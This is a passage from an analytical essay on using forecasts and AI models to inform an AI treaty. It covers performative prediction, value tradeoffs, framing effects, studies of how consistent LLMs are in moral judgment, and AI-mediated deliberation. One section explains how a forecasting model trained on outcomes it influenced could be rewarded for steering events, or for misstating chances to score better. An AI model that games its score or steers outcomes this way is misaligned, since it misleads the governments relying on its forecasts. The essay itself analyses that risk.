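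The direction of the error may depend on who is guessing. Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that politicians in four countries overestimated how conservative the public was, as earlier research had found in the United States. Research discussed in an interview with the political scientist Alex Furnas, published by the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, found less evidence of a general conservative bias and more evidence that elites tend to assume the public shares their views. If that is right, an official who dislikes the AI treaty will tend to overestimate how many voters dislike it too, and may sincerely report that it is politically impossible.

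### Does correcting the error change behavior?

The evidence that such beliefs affect behavior is mixed. Walgrave and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment on state legislators in New Mexico as evidence that politicians act on what they believe the public wants. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that giving legislators accurate information about the other party's supporters made the legislators less willing to back undemocratic practices (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*).

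Other corrections have had little effect. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 US legislators data on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at the data in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who looked were no more accurate afterwards. When Geiger and colleagues told people how many others in their country accepted climate change, the only change was that they became slightly more willing to voice pro-climate views, which could have been due to chance. Some earlier experiments had more encouraging results, but many of them used invented figures, which may have exaggerated the level of agreement.

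None of these experiments tested whether a government will join a treaty when it learns that others are willing, and small average effects on individuals are a poor guide to that. In the ten-state example, convincing the six that five others will sign has no effect, but convincing them that six others will sign leads all of them to join.

### Who gains from a misleading forecast

An advocate of the ten-state treaty has reason to predict eight signatures, and an opponent has reason to predict two, whatever they believe. If the six states trust the prediction, it comes true, and nobody can use the outcome to show that it was insincere. We can't correct for this by assuming that advocates exaggerate, because campaigners who fear complacency have reason to understate their chances. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay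 at home because a forecast made victory look certain.

Even a forecaster who doesn't care about the treaty may gain by misstating its chances, because the Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event. The same paper models forecasts that move the actual chance towards the forecast. Suppose a treaty has a 40% chance and a published forecast moves that chance halfway to the published figure. An honest forecast of 40% leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 0% lowers the chance to 20% and has a better expected score of 0.20.

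Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between scoring well by learning what will happen and scoring well by steering events towards what is easier to predict. Training an AI model on questions that have already resolved can reward only learning, because the model's forecasts cannot change those outcomes. If a developer trained a widely used model on the outcomes of forecasts the model had already given to governments, the training could also reward steering.

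### When many officials ask the same model

When states share an AI model, its forecast can help them coordinate as a public announcement would, even if every official receives it in private. Suppose each of the six undecided states follows an adviser who has an 80% chance of predicting eight signatures and a 20% chance of predicting two. At least five of the six must join for each to have the six partners it wants. If the advisers are independent, enough states join about 66% of the time. If all six states get the same answer from one model with the same odds, enough join 80% of the time.

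But a model may make the same mistake about every treaty. If it generally underestimates diplomacy, it could predict two signatures each time, and only two states would sign. Observers would see only correct forecasts, whereas if the states had separate advisers, a few of the undecided ones would probably sign now and then, showing that they had been willing. The developer might then train the next version on treaty failures that the earlier version had helped to cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining of this kind can settle on a model that looks best on the data it has influenced, even if another model would do better, and they compare the result to an echo chamber.

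Whoever controls the model would also gain influence over which treaties succeed. That influence has limits, because officials who word their questions differently may get different answers, and Washington and Beijing would probably consult different models. However, those models may share many of the same errors.

### Publishing the conditions of a forecast

*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommends wording forecasts as conditional statements and showing several scenarios side by side. For the ten-state treaty, a forecaster could write, "Two states will sign if the undecided six expect failure, and eight will sign if they expect success." This forecast is true whatever happens, and the six learn from it that success is possible. None of them learns what the other five will expect, so a cautious government may still stay out.

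A forecaster can also separate the chance that governments will try from the chance that they will succeed if they do. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a serious attempt at the AI treaty was 10%, and the chance that an attempt would succeed was 40%, which gave the treaty a 4% chance overall. If publishing only the 4% discouraged the governments and halved the chance of an attempt, the treaty's chance would fall to 2%. Publishing both the 10% and the 40% would show officials that most of the doubt concerns their own willingness to start. If that doubled the chance of an attempt, the treaty's chance would rise to 8%. Publishing the 40% could still affect the outcome, because negotiators who expect to fail may offer fewer concessions, but forecasters can estimate it without assuming that the governments will stay reluctant to try.

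Negotiators can make forecasts matter less by changing the treaty's terms. If the ten-state treaty took effect only after seven states had signed, each of the six could sign without risking being bound with too few partners, whatever it expected the others to do. An AI treaty could also require ratification by both the United States and China, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. Neither government would then have to limit its own developers alone, but either could block the treaty by not ratifying it.

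## Can a weighing of values be checked at all?

Even if the United States and China could agree on the treaty, someone would have to judge whether a lower risk of catastrophe was worth delaying new medicines. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a judgment correct, and therefore about how an adviser could get it wrong and who might judge better.

### What would make a tradeoff correct

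Moral realists think there is a fact about whether the exchange is good, whatever anyone believes. If they are right, everyone could be mistaken, and an expert would be someone who gets such facts right more often than other people. But it is hard to tell who the experts are, because no event shows whose moral judgments were right.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method that people can use whether or not such facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that they start from their considered judgments, the ones they make when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. They look for general principles that would account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles,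 the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics.

Suppose a minister thinks the treaty is not worth a five-year delay to new medicines. The minister also supports strict limits on research with dangerous viruses, although these slow the development of vaccines, and believes that governments should make large sacrifices to avoid even unlikely disasters. The minister could accept the treaty, decide that the virus rules are too strict, or find a relevant difference between the cases, such as stronger evidence that the viruses are dangerous. On this account, a judgment is wrong if it does not fit with the rest of what the person believes after reflection. An adviser can point out the conflict, but the minister decides which belief to give up.

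Some realists, such as David Brink, treat a reflective equilibrium as evidence of moral truth. Richard Brandt objected that people's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so the method may produce only a consistent fiction. Someone certain that random killing is a duty might still be certain after applying the method. Defenders reply that few such views would survive a serious look at all the arguments, and that a scientist can also follow scientific procedure while holding absurd, unshakeable beliefs.

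Careful people can also reach different equilibria. T. M. Scanlon advises tracing where their reasoning diverged, perhaps over a starting judgment or a principle that only one of them considered, and asking who made the better decision at that point. Sometimes neither did, and both views may be justified. Tracing the divergence would help a government understand why two advisers disagree, but it would not always resolve the disagreement.

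Other philosophers doubt that one scale can rank every pair of options. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) describes incommensurable things as those that "lack a common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

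A minister who is torn over the treaty can try the same test. If signing and refusing were exactly equal in value, shortening the delay to medicines by a month should make signing the better choice. If the minister is still torn, the two options were probably not equal.

Raz concluded that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equal. Chang thinks they can still be comparable, through a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang argues that one small step along the series cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

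John Broome explains the same cases by vagueness. On his view, "better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and no fourth relation is needed. It is also possible that one option is better and we don't know which. The minister's test cannot separate these explanations, because the minister could remain torn under any of them. But they lead to different advice. If we don't know which option is better, more research may help. If the options are on a par, no further fact will favor one of them, and Chang holds that people can then create a reason by committing to one. In that case, an expert could still say that some third option is worse than both, but would be wrong to insist that signing, or refusing, was the only correct choice.

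### Checks that do not depend on the right weights

Whichever view is right, we can check parts of a tradeoff. Suppose policy A is a strict limit on AI training and policy B is a looser one. An analyst scores the benefits of each from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest benefit that seems plausible).

| Policy | Safety | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If safety gets a weight of w and growth gets the rest, the totals are

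A = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

B = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

so A wins only if 0.9w is more than 0.5, which means a weight on safety above about 0.56. Ministers who give safety 0.6 and 0.9 have very different values, but both should choose A. Ministers at 0.2 and 0.5 should both choose B. Those at 0.5 and 0.6 nearly agree about values and should choose differently. The ministers therefore don't have to agree on a weight, only on which side of 0.56 it lies. Analysts call this kind of test a sensitivity analysis. If every weight that anyone is prepared to defend lies between 0.6 and 0.8, A wins and the argument about the exact figure can stop.

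The threshold also shows how much depends on the facts:

threshold = B's lead on growth / (B's lead on growth + A's lead on safety) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.56.

Suppose engineers find that developers could hide a lot of training from inspectors, and the analyst lowers A's safety score from 0.9 to 0.7. A's lead on safety falls to 0.2, and the threshold rises to 0.71. A minister who gives safety a weight of 0.6 should now switch to B, though their values haven't changed. Some disputes that seem to be about how much safety matters are really about how well inspection works, and evidence can settle those.

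An adviser should also state the weights and what the scores stand for. If the analyst redraws the growth scale so that 1 means twice as much growth as before, the growth scores fall to 0.15 and 0.4 and the threshold drops to 0.38. A minister who weights the two goals equally would then get A instead of B, although the policies are the same. Asking for an exchange rate is safer. On the original scale, A wins if a point of safety is worth more than 1.25 points of growth, and the analyst can translate that into percentage points of risk and years of delay.

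*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) presents a tool for comparing AI policies. Its attributes, scoring rules and weights are explicit, so users can see whether they agree with its priorities. The tool measures how much a proposal emphasizes each goal, not whether the proposal is desirable.

Even the formula contains a value judgment, because it assumes that a point of growth is worth the same however much growth a policy already delivers. Suppose a compromise policy scores 0.65 on safety and 0.55 on growth. Either A or B beats it at every possible weight. But someone who judges a policy by its weakest result would prefer the compromise, because its lowest score is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for B and 0.3 for A.

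A single weight can also hardly represent Raz's and Chang's cases, but a range of weights can. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if reason permits a preference for either. If weights from 0.4 to 0.7 are all reasonable, A and B are on a par in this sense. Raising A's growth score slightly, to 0.32, moves the threshold only to about 0.55. That is still inside the range, so the small improvement does not settle the choice, just as a slightly better legal career did not.

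An auditor can also check whether a government treats like cases alike. A ministry that gives safety a weight of 0.7 when it regulates AI and 0.3 when it regulates laboratories should explain the difference. No weights can produce a circular ranking, such as one that puts a strict limit above a loose one, the loose one above a voluntary code, and the voluntary code above the strict limit.

A series of choices can also lead to a worse policy even when each choice is reasonable. A government that thinks A and B are on a par might replace A with a slightly worse version of B, and later replace that with a slightly worse version of A. Each step is permissible, but the final policy is clearly worse than the original. Broome thinks this is not irrational if the government disowns its earlier choice, though it would be puzzling to endorse both choices at once.

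A minister who always gives growth no weight would pass the tests of openness and consistency. A realist could say the minister is wrong, but would need a moral argument to show it.

### How the question changes the answer

All of this assumes that people have fairly stable weights to report. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose between two programs for responding to a disaster that threatens, say, 800 lives. One program saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read how many would die, but the two descriptions are equivalent.

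Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave such choices to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In the first choice they saw, 79% of the philosophers took the risky option when the wording was about deaths, but 32% did when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other group were 83% and 43%. Making people pause and telling them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect, and it was no smaller among those who claimed expertise on framing effects.

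The order in which participants saw cases also affected their judgments. They judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, a person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills a bystander, and in the other, the person pushes or drops someone into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they saw the diversion first, and 56% did when they saw it second. According to a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed such findings.

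The participants may have been responding sensibly to the wording. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording had less influence on the second choice people saw, and because experts would know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

These results pose a problem for reflective equilibrium, which relies on considered judgments. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted a general moral principle afterwards (62% or 46%, depending on the order), but the later study did not reproduce that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who know about framing effects can allow for them. An official could ask a minister about a policy twice, once in terms of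 jobs lost and once in terms of jobs kept. If the two answers imply weights on safety of 0.65 and 0.8, both favor policy A, so the difference does not affect the choice. If they imply 0.5 and 0.65, the choice depends on the wording.

### Moral experts and taking their word

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have an advantage because they understand moral concepts, have practice in judging arguments and can spend their working hours on moral problems. The framing experiments weaken the case for trusting philosophers' immediate verdicts. They do less to weaken the claim that philosophers are good at finding inconsistencies and hidden assumptions, since most of the evidence concerns quick reactions to puzzle cases. That skill is useful on any of the accounts above. It is a reason to listen to a philosopher's argument about the treaty, but not to adopt the weight the philosopher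 gives to safety.

A separate dispute is whether anyone should accept a moral conclusion on another person's word. Most of us would believe a chemist who said a compound was poisonous, but it seems odder to conclude that eating meat is wrong just because a reliable friend said so. Alison Hills argues that we should aim to understand why an act is wrong, because we need that understanding to justify our choices and deal with new cases, and being told only that the act is wrong does not provide it. Defenders of moral testimony reply that we sometimes have good reason to distrust our own judgment. For example, a minister whose constituency depends on data centers may judge the treaty less fairly than an adviser with nothing at stake.

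The reply is strongest if there are moral facts and the minister can tell who is reliable about them. If correctness means fit with the minister's own considered judgments, an adviser's verdict can at most prompt the minister to reconsider. And if the options are on a par, the adviser has no single right verdict to pass on.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to build a moral expert in software. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, a medical ethicist rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and said which response was right. The program then inferred a rule that reproduced those verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice only approximated what its one trainer would have said.

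*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a related warning from Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent. A minister who repeats a model's verdict on the treaty would be much like the person who stops eating meat on a friend's word.

### How stable are AI models' moral judgments?

Language models learn from the writing of a great many people, so they don't depend on one trainer as MedEthEx does. But it is unclear whether they have anything like a settled set of weights for values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of physical harm, and then checked whether any ranking could produce the answers. Each model judged six sets of cases, with every pair shown in both orders,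 making 60 tests in all.

In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking. The model followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight tests. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or changed how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least serious.

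When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad, much as most people rank them. But the averages matched none of the individual sets. Published averages can therefore make a model look far more principled than it will be when an official asks it a single question. The researchers took the answers before the models wrote any reasoning, however, and models may answer differently when they can reason first.

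Tests on everyday dilemmas produce similar results. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had four older models assign blame. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as might change if the model answered again. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the same facts, changed 24.3%.

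How the researchers set the task mattered even more. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three sets of instructions. Some of this inconsistency may be measurement error, because one version allowed free-form answers, and the two people who checked how these were classified agreed 66% of the time. But even the two structured versions matched in only 67.6% of cases.

Smaller changes to a prompt can also alter a model's judgment. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotional but irrelevant text shifted judgments by more than 30%. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), models' positions depended on whether a question was phrased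 positively or negatively. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes models that favored inaction even more than people do and, unlike people, were biased between "yes" and "no". An official should therefore ask a model both "Should we sign the treaty?" and "Should we stay out of it?"

Making a model more consistent may not make it a better judge. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to give the same verdict when the order of the options changed. After training, it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, and sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

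*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes a more favorable case. It re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written checklists of what a good answer to each dilemma should consider. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models' answers had covered 68–72% of the checklists. When the models were asked to write checklists instead, they captured 84–89% of the philosophers' points. In another comparison, of 11 models, the points that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by 2.26 to 1.

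This is good evidence that models can list what matters in a dilemma, but much weaker evidence that they can weigh it. Mistral 7B, a small and now very old model, captured 86% of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89%, so the test barely separates a weak model from a strong one. An official could reasonably ask a model what a treaty assessment has left out, and then decide how much each item should count.

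The treaty question may also be harder than a typical test, because the proposal an official receives won't have its moral features marked. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that researchers often give models dilemmas with the moral features already highlighted, and seldom test whether a model notices that it needs more information.

### Whose values the answers resemble

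The values that models express often resemble those of particular groups. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared models' answers with survey responses from many countries. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 gave the answers closest to those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations. According to the paper, this resemblance is not necessarily bad.

Asking a model a question in another language does not reliably get an answer that reflects the values of that language's speakers. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' judgments varied with the language of the question, but the judgments matched the speakers' values inconsistently.

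Models can also share people's preferences but hold them more or less strongly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested whom models would spare when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident. On an index of how strongly each feature affected the choice, the preference for sparing law-abiding people was 0.8 for most GPT-4o models and 0.4 for humans. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the models, at 0.2 compared with 0.5. A model could therefore favor the same goals as the public but choose a different policy, if it weighs those goals differently enough to change which option ranks first.

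Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests measure whether a model matches human judgments. A realist would object that the humans may be wrong. A follower of Rawls would want the model to match the user's own considered judgments, which average agreement with strangers does not measure. Whose weights a government should adopt is also a question of collective choice, and showing that a model matches one population does not settle it.

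### Why a high rating is not correctness

Readers often rate AI's moral advice highly. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and had it answer the same letters. In a pilot study, readers who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 57% of the time. A small group of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose it 55.5% of the time, a preference that could easily be due to chance.

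In the main experiment, with 642 people, when participants saw only the dilemma, they preferred to consult an AI in 27.4% of cases. When they read both replies, they chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases with the sources named and 53.7% with the sources hidden. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the first figure is not fully comparable with the others, because participants were first asked whose advice they wanted and then which reply was more useful. The last two figures came from the same question about the same replies, so the difference between them reflects what readers thought of the source.

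These readers rated the advice for usefulness and had no right answer to compare it with. Meincke and colleagues say their study cannot separate the substance of the advice from how well it was written. A similar dispute followed an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), in which Americans rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

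Readers in Meincke's main experiment gave both the AI's advice and Appiah's an average rating of about 5 out of 7. Two advisers can give opposite answers to the same letter and both receive a 5, although a realist would say that at least one of them is wrong. If the options are on a par, both answers could deserve the rating, but then the reader could not use it to choose between them.

Researchers could directly measure how much style influences readers' ratings by having one model write equally polished advice for opposite conclusions on the same dilemma. If readers rated the two versions about equally, a high rating would not indicate which conclusion to accept.

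## Can public agreement or a fair procedure stand in for a right answer?

Governments usually decide tradeoffs by a vote, in parliament or occasionally in a referendum, without first establishing whether a right answer exists. They treat the result as binding, which ends the argument for a time. Whether the vote also makes the result right depends on what kind of procedure it is.

John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice, and *Procedural justice* (2015) summarizes his examples. A procedure is perfect if it guarantees the right result, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A criminal trial is imperfect because it should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules guarantees that it will. A lottery is an example of pure procedural justice. No particular winner is the right one beforehand, so the result is just only because the draw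 was fair.

Neither public agreement nor a fair procedure can make a feasibility judgment correct. Even a unanimous vote that inspectors could find every hidden data center could be wrong. It is less clear whether a vote can settle a value tradeoff. If there are moral facts, as realists think, a vote on the treaty's worth can also be wrong. If the options are on a par, or the answer depends on what citizens themselves value, the vote is more like a fair lottery, whose result is acceptable because the procedure was fair. Even then, a fair vote couldn't justify choosing a treaty that was worse than an available alternative in every respect.

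This difference affects whether a prediction can replace a vote. A reliable prediction of what a careful jury would decide is useful evidence of guilt. But showing that you would have won a lottery that never took place doesn't entitle you to the prize. Likewise, if a fair vote is what makes a tradeoff right, people have to actually vote, because a prediction of the result can't make it right.

### Why not flip a coin?

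Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that fairness can't fully explain why votes bind people. If a coin flip decided whether to sign the treaty, everyone would have the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero, and the flip would be much cheaper than an election. Yet few people would feel bound by it. Estlund concludes that we expect voting to find good decisions more often than chance would, and that its authority comes partly from its tendency to do so.

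Estlund's model is the jury. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent still has a duty, within limits, not to open the cell. The jailer would have no such duty if courts convicted people at random.

Estlund denies that this view justifies rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Citizens can reasonably doubt that someone is an expert on what is just, and they don't have to surrender their moral judgment to that person. Democracy therefore has to be better than random and the most accurate of the procedures that all reasonable points of view could accept, even if a procedure outside that group would be more accurate.

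Fairness alone doesn't justify deciding by vote, even after public debate. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund imagines citizens debating the options and then choosing at random among those that still have any support. This is as fair as a vote, and arguably fairer to unpopular views, so someone who still prefers to count votes must want something besides fairness.

Defenders of a purely procedural view reply that they want a particular kind of equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Thomas Christiano holds that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, while Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny hold that democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. A coin flip doesn't subordinate anyone either, but it does take the decision out of citizens' hands, so the reply seems stronger when it appeals to self-government,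 as Cristina Lafont's does. Proceduralists also point out that people disagree about what would count as a good outcome, so they have no shared standard for judging whether a procedure is accurate.

Estlund's view is hard to use as a check because no event will show whether voters beat chance at weighing safety against growth. On his view, a vote gives citizens a moral reason to comply with the result, but not an especially strong reason to believe it is correct.

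### Three officials and two questions

Voting also has a logical limit. Suppose three officials must advise on the treaty, and each would pursue it only if it is feasible and worthwhile. One, an economist, thinks the treaty would slow growth too much. Another, an engineer, thinks inspectors could never detect hidden training.

| | Is it feasible? | Is it worth its cost? | Should we pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
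| Diplomat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each official's views are consistent, the committee holds both that the treaty is feasible and worth its cost and that the government should not pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern discussion of this problem to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who noticed in 1986 that it could arise among judges deciding a case.

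The committee recommends the treaty if it votes on the two premises and deduces the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, shows that such conflicts need not be rare. If each member is equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers, the two methods disagree about a quarter of the time in a large group. Under other assumptions, they can disagree almost every time. Suppose each citizen has a 60% chance of thinking the treaty feasible and, independently, a 60% chance of thinking it worth its cost. In a large population, each premise will almost certainly win with about 60% of the vote, but the treaty will lose because only about 36% (0.6 × 0.6) will accept both premises.

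List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can simultaneously accept every consistent set of individual answers, give each person equal weight, decide every question by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group answers. A committee has to give up at least one of these. If it votes only on the premises, it gives up deciding every question by the same rule, because the conclusion is derived from those votes whatever the members think of it.

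It also gives members a reason to misreport their judgments. The economist, who opposes the treaty, could falsely call it infeasible, and the answer would look like an ordinary technical judgment. The committee would then find the treaty infeasible by two votes to one and reject it.

### Dividing the work between forecasters and the public

A government could ask forecasters whether the treaty is feasible and the public whether it is worth the lost growth. The government can check forecasters' records, at least on related questions, but forecasters have no special standing to decide how much growth other people should give up. The economist could also no longer disguise an objection about growth as a doubt about inspections.

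But a yes or no from each group isn't enough, because whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the public considers a successful treaty, after counting the growth it would cost, to be worth five times as much as the effort and political capital that an attempt would use up. Then

lowest acceptable chance of success = cost of an attempt / net value of success = 1/5 = 20%.

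The government should try if the forecasters put the chance at 40%, but not if they put it at 10%. Citizens could set the 20% threshold before they see any forecast, so that they couldn't adjust it to get the answer they wanted.

The committee's problem remains even if the officials use numbers. Suppose the diplomat and the economist put the chance of success at 40%, and the engineer puts it at 10%. The diplomat and the engineer would accept a 20% chance, but the economist would insist on 60%. The middle estimate is 40% and the middle requirement is 20%, so the government should go ahead, although two of the three officials are against it. A government that divides the work this way should expect to adopt some policies that most people would reject if asked about the policy as a whole. But it would have a clearer record of why it acted. If inspections later failed, everyone could see that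 the forecast was at fault and not the public's values.

List describes two attitudes to this choice. A "minimal liberal" wants the group to decide only on the action and leave people's reasons private, because people can often agree on an action, such as protecting a forest, without agreeing on why. Someone at the other extreme wants the group to decide publicly on its reasons too, so that it can defend its actions. The second attitude suits the treaty better, because one of the reasons is a factual claim that evidence might correct.

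### Giving citizens time to think

Discussion might also reduce the conflict by getting people to see an issue in similar terms, even if they still disagree. List cites some evidence of this from research on preferences, but warns that it may not work if people start too far apart.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had better information. Organizers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a few days to read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question opposing experts, and then survey them again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Whether to pay more for renewable energy is a value tradeoff. The increase shows that an ordinary survey can poorly represent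 what people think about such a tradeoff after studying it, but it doesn't show that their later view is closer to the truth.

In 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major issues, while a control group answered the same survey questions at home. Participants' opinions became much less polarized. A year later, the two groups still differed in how they voted, and Fishkin and his colleagues attributed this to participants' greater political engagement. The weekend therefore had a lasting effect, but the difference in voting does not prove that participants kept their new opinions on each policy.

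Citizens' assemblies are usually smaller, last longer and end with recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 citizens and a judge as its chair. On abortion, 64% of the members who voted favored making it lawful without restriction as to reasons, and in May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. British Columbia's assembly was a worse guide to what the public would accept. In 2004 its members voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. The proposal won 58% in a referendum the next year, short of the 60% it needed, and 39% in a second referendum in 2009.

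The members may have disagreed with the voters because they had studied electoral systems for months, or because they had spent those months with people who care unusually strongly about the subject. The votes can't show which explanation is right. Random selection doesn't rule out the second, because many people decline the invitation. Organizers can balance those who accept by age, sex and region, but not easily by their willingness to give up weekends for politics.

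An assembly on the AI treaty would depend heavily on its briefing papers. Few members would arrive with a view on whether inspectors can detect hidden training, and they might reach a different verdict if the papers described detection as "difficult" than if they gave it a 40% chance of success. The organizers could include several forecasters' estimates and let each side check the wording.

### Letting AI look for common ground

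Assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using AI to do some of the mediator's work. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the British experiment whose data it reanalyzes. People in groups of four or five rated their agreement with a proposal, such as raising the minimum wage, from 1 to 7 and privately wrote down their opinions. One language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how much each member would like them. Members rated and criticized the statements, and the system produced a revised version.

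According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, where 50% would mean no preference. The AI's statements also included minority views, not just the majority's. The advantage is modest, but a machine can work with thousands of groups at once.

However, a statement can be popular within a group and still be wrong. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine as giving participants no information and looking only for common ground among people who are already informed. The machine therefore does nothing to correct a mistake they all share.

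*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the statement people most agree with may conflict with the theory behind its name. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a system could instead report what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, as an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. A minister would learn more from "we all want accident reporting, but we disagree about delaying new medicines" than from a statement that mentioned only accident reporting.

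### Is the agreement just vague wording?

People might agree with a statement only because each reads it differently. Dong and colleagues tested this by measuring how much readers disagree about what a policy allows. If x is the share of readers who think a policy permits a given action, then, in the simplest case,

ambiguity = 4x(1 − x),

averaged over many actions. The score is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. "Neither country may train dangerous AI" would probably score high, because readers would disagree about which systems are dangerous. A numerical cap on computing power would score lower.

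Dong and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that vaguer statements did not win broader support. In four large online discussions, on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, a statement's ambiguity was not significantly related to its appeal across both main opinion groups. The Habermas Machine's vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, with little change in disagreement. Vagueness seems to have weakened support among enthusiasts without winning over opponents.

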